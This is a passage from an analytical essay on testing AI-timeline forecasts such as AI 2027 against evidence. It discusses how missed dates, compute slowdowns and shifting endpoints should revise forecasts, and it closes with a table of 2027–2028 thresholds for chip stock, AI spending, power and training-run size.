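If every missed date is just replaced with a later one, no evidence can count against the fast scenarios. Ord worries about a related problem, that people will treat 2027 as a deadline and dismiss the whole subject when it passes. *AI 2027* was meant as an illustration, but many news reports presented it as a sharp prediction.

Evidence can still count against a forecast that states probabilities. Kokotajlo's distribution has a median of 2030. If the AI it describes has not arrived by January 2029, ruling out the earlier dates moves the median to early 2033, even if nothing else in his view changes. He would also lose credibility relative to forecasters who had thought early arrival less likely. Ord gives about a 10% chance of transformative AI by early 2029, compared with Kokotajlo's 28% for his somewhat different milestone. Someone who had trusted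 the two equally would then give Ord's forecast 56% of the weight and Kokotajlo's 44%, which is a small shift, but several missed dates would add up.

A forecaster can fairly blame a delay on slower compute growth if the delay is no longer than the slowdown could cause. Halving compute growth would add roughly four months to a year to the time needed for an eightfold increase in time horizons, so a five-year delay would need some other explanation. The same rule has to apply when progress is faster than expected. Kokotajlo and Lifland did bring their dates forward in 2026 when new measurements of time horizons came out.

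The endpoint is the less definite part of these forecasts. Ord notes that even if METR's trend in time horizons continues perfectly, nobody knows what horizon corresponds to AGI. Kokotajlo moved his date partly because he lowered his estimate of the horizon required for full automation of coding. He may have had good reasons, but a forecaster who can raise that requirement later could explain away any result. To prevent this, forecasters would have to fix the required horizon in advance and count the forecast as wrong if models passed it without fully automating coding.

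The claim that takeoff will be fast once AI has automated research is harder to test because it includes no date for that automation. Its supporters can truthfully say that no spending slump before then could refute it, but they can't count the lack of a refutation as evidence for it.

### Scenarios set before and after 2028

Spending usually takes a year or more to affect the supply of compute, so a slump that begins in late 2027 can't explain why the events of *AI 2027* failed to happen on time. If no company has a superhuman coder at the end of that year even though the world has close to 100 million H100-equivalents, the cause won't be a shortage of chips. *AI 2027* will have been wrong about AI or about how companies use their chips.

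Supporters of the forecast could partly defend it by pointing out that the largest known training runs are far smaller than Dean assumed. But if the chips existed and companies used them for other things, the forecast was still wrong about what companies would do.

Forecasts centered on 2028 to 2030, such as Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for automated coding, are much more exposed to a slowdown. If halving the growth in compute at the start of 2028 slowed AI progress to between 50% and 75% of its old pace, Kokotajlo's mid-2028 date would slip by only two to six months, because little of the remaining progress would happen after the slowdown began. Lifland's mid-2030 date would slip by between ten months and two and a half years, to between the spring of 2031 and the start of 2033.

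By then, according to Todd, slower growth in chipmaking would also be limiting compute. A slump in 2028 therefore matters more to a forecaster with later dates, who could also more fairly cite it as a reason if the predictions don't come true on time.

### Readings for the end of 2027 and 2028

The table gives rough thresholds for judging the buildout. For 2027, "on path" means within about 10% of Dean's forecast. For 2028, it means the chip stock has kept growing at close to 2.25x, and spending and power have grown enough to support it. The training-run figure for 2028 is Nesov's estimate of what a $140 billion system could do.

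"Stopped" means little or no increase over the previous year. The 2028 thresholds assume that 2027 was on path. Power figures cover only what was added during the year, because estimates of the total differ widely in what they include. Training runs will be the hardest to judge from outside.

If power growth slowed in 2028, few people would be surprised, because forecasts already show a shortfall that year. Both sides expect the slowdown, so it would do little to show which is right. A fall in spending while chips and power were plentiful would be more informative, because it would suggest weak demand.

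| Reading | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | What it would show | What it would not show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip stock on path | 90M H100-equivalents or more | 200M or more | Manufacturers and builders kept up with the assumed growth | That AI speeds up research |
| Chip stock slowed | 50M–90M | 110M–200M | Scenarios with later dates have probably lost time | Why growth slowed |
| Chip stock stopped | Under 50M | Under 110M | The assumption of fast growth has failed | That AI can't take off on existing chips |
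| AI spending on path | $900B or more | $1.35T or more | Buyers still expect AI to pay | That they are right, or that prices stayed low enough for compute to keep pace |
| AI spending slowed | $650B–$900B | $1.1T–$1.35T | Compute will probably grow more slowly within a year or two | That customers want less AI |
| AI spending stopped | Under $650B | Under $1.1T | Buyers lack money, sites, chips or confidence | That the chip stock has stopped growing |
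| Power on path | 30 GW added or more | 50 GW added or more | New chips have somewhere to run | How much of the compute goes to research |
| Power slowed | 10–30 GW | 10–50 GW | Fewer new sites opened than the path requires | Whether power, chips or customers were lacking |
| Power stopped | Under 10 GW | Under 10 GW | Hardly any new AI sites opened | That compute has stopped growing, since owners can put new chips in old sites |
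| Largest training run on path | 2 × 10^28 FLOP or more | 5 × 10^28 or more | A developer had the chips and chose to train at this scale | That the model can automate coding |
| Largest training run slowed | 10^27 to 2 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^28 to 5 × 10^28 | Training grew more slowly than assumed | That research slowed, since the chips may have gone to experiments |
| Largest training run stopped | Under 10^27 | Under 2 × 10^28 | Developers could not train larger models, or chose not to | That chips were scarce, since a deliberate pause would give the same reading |
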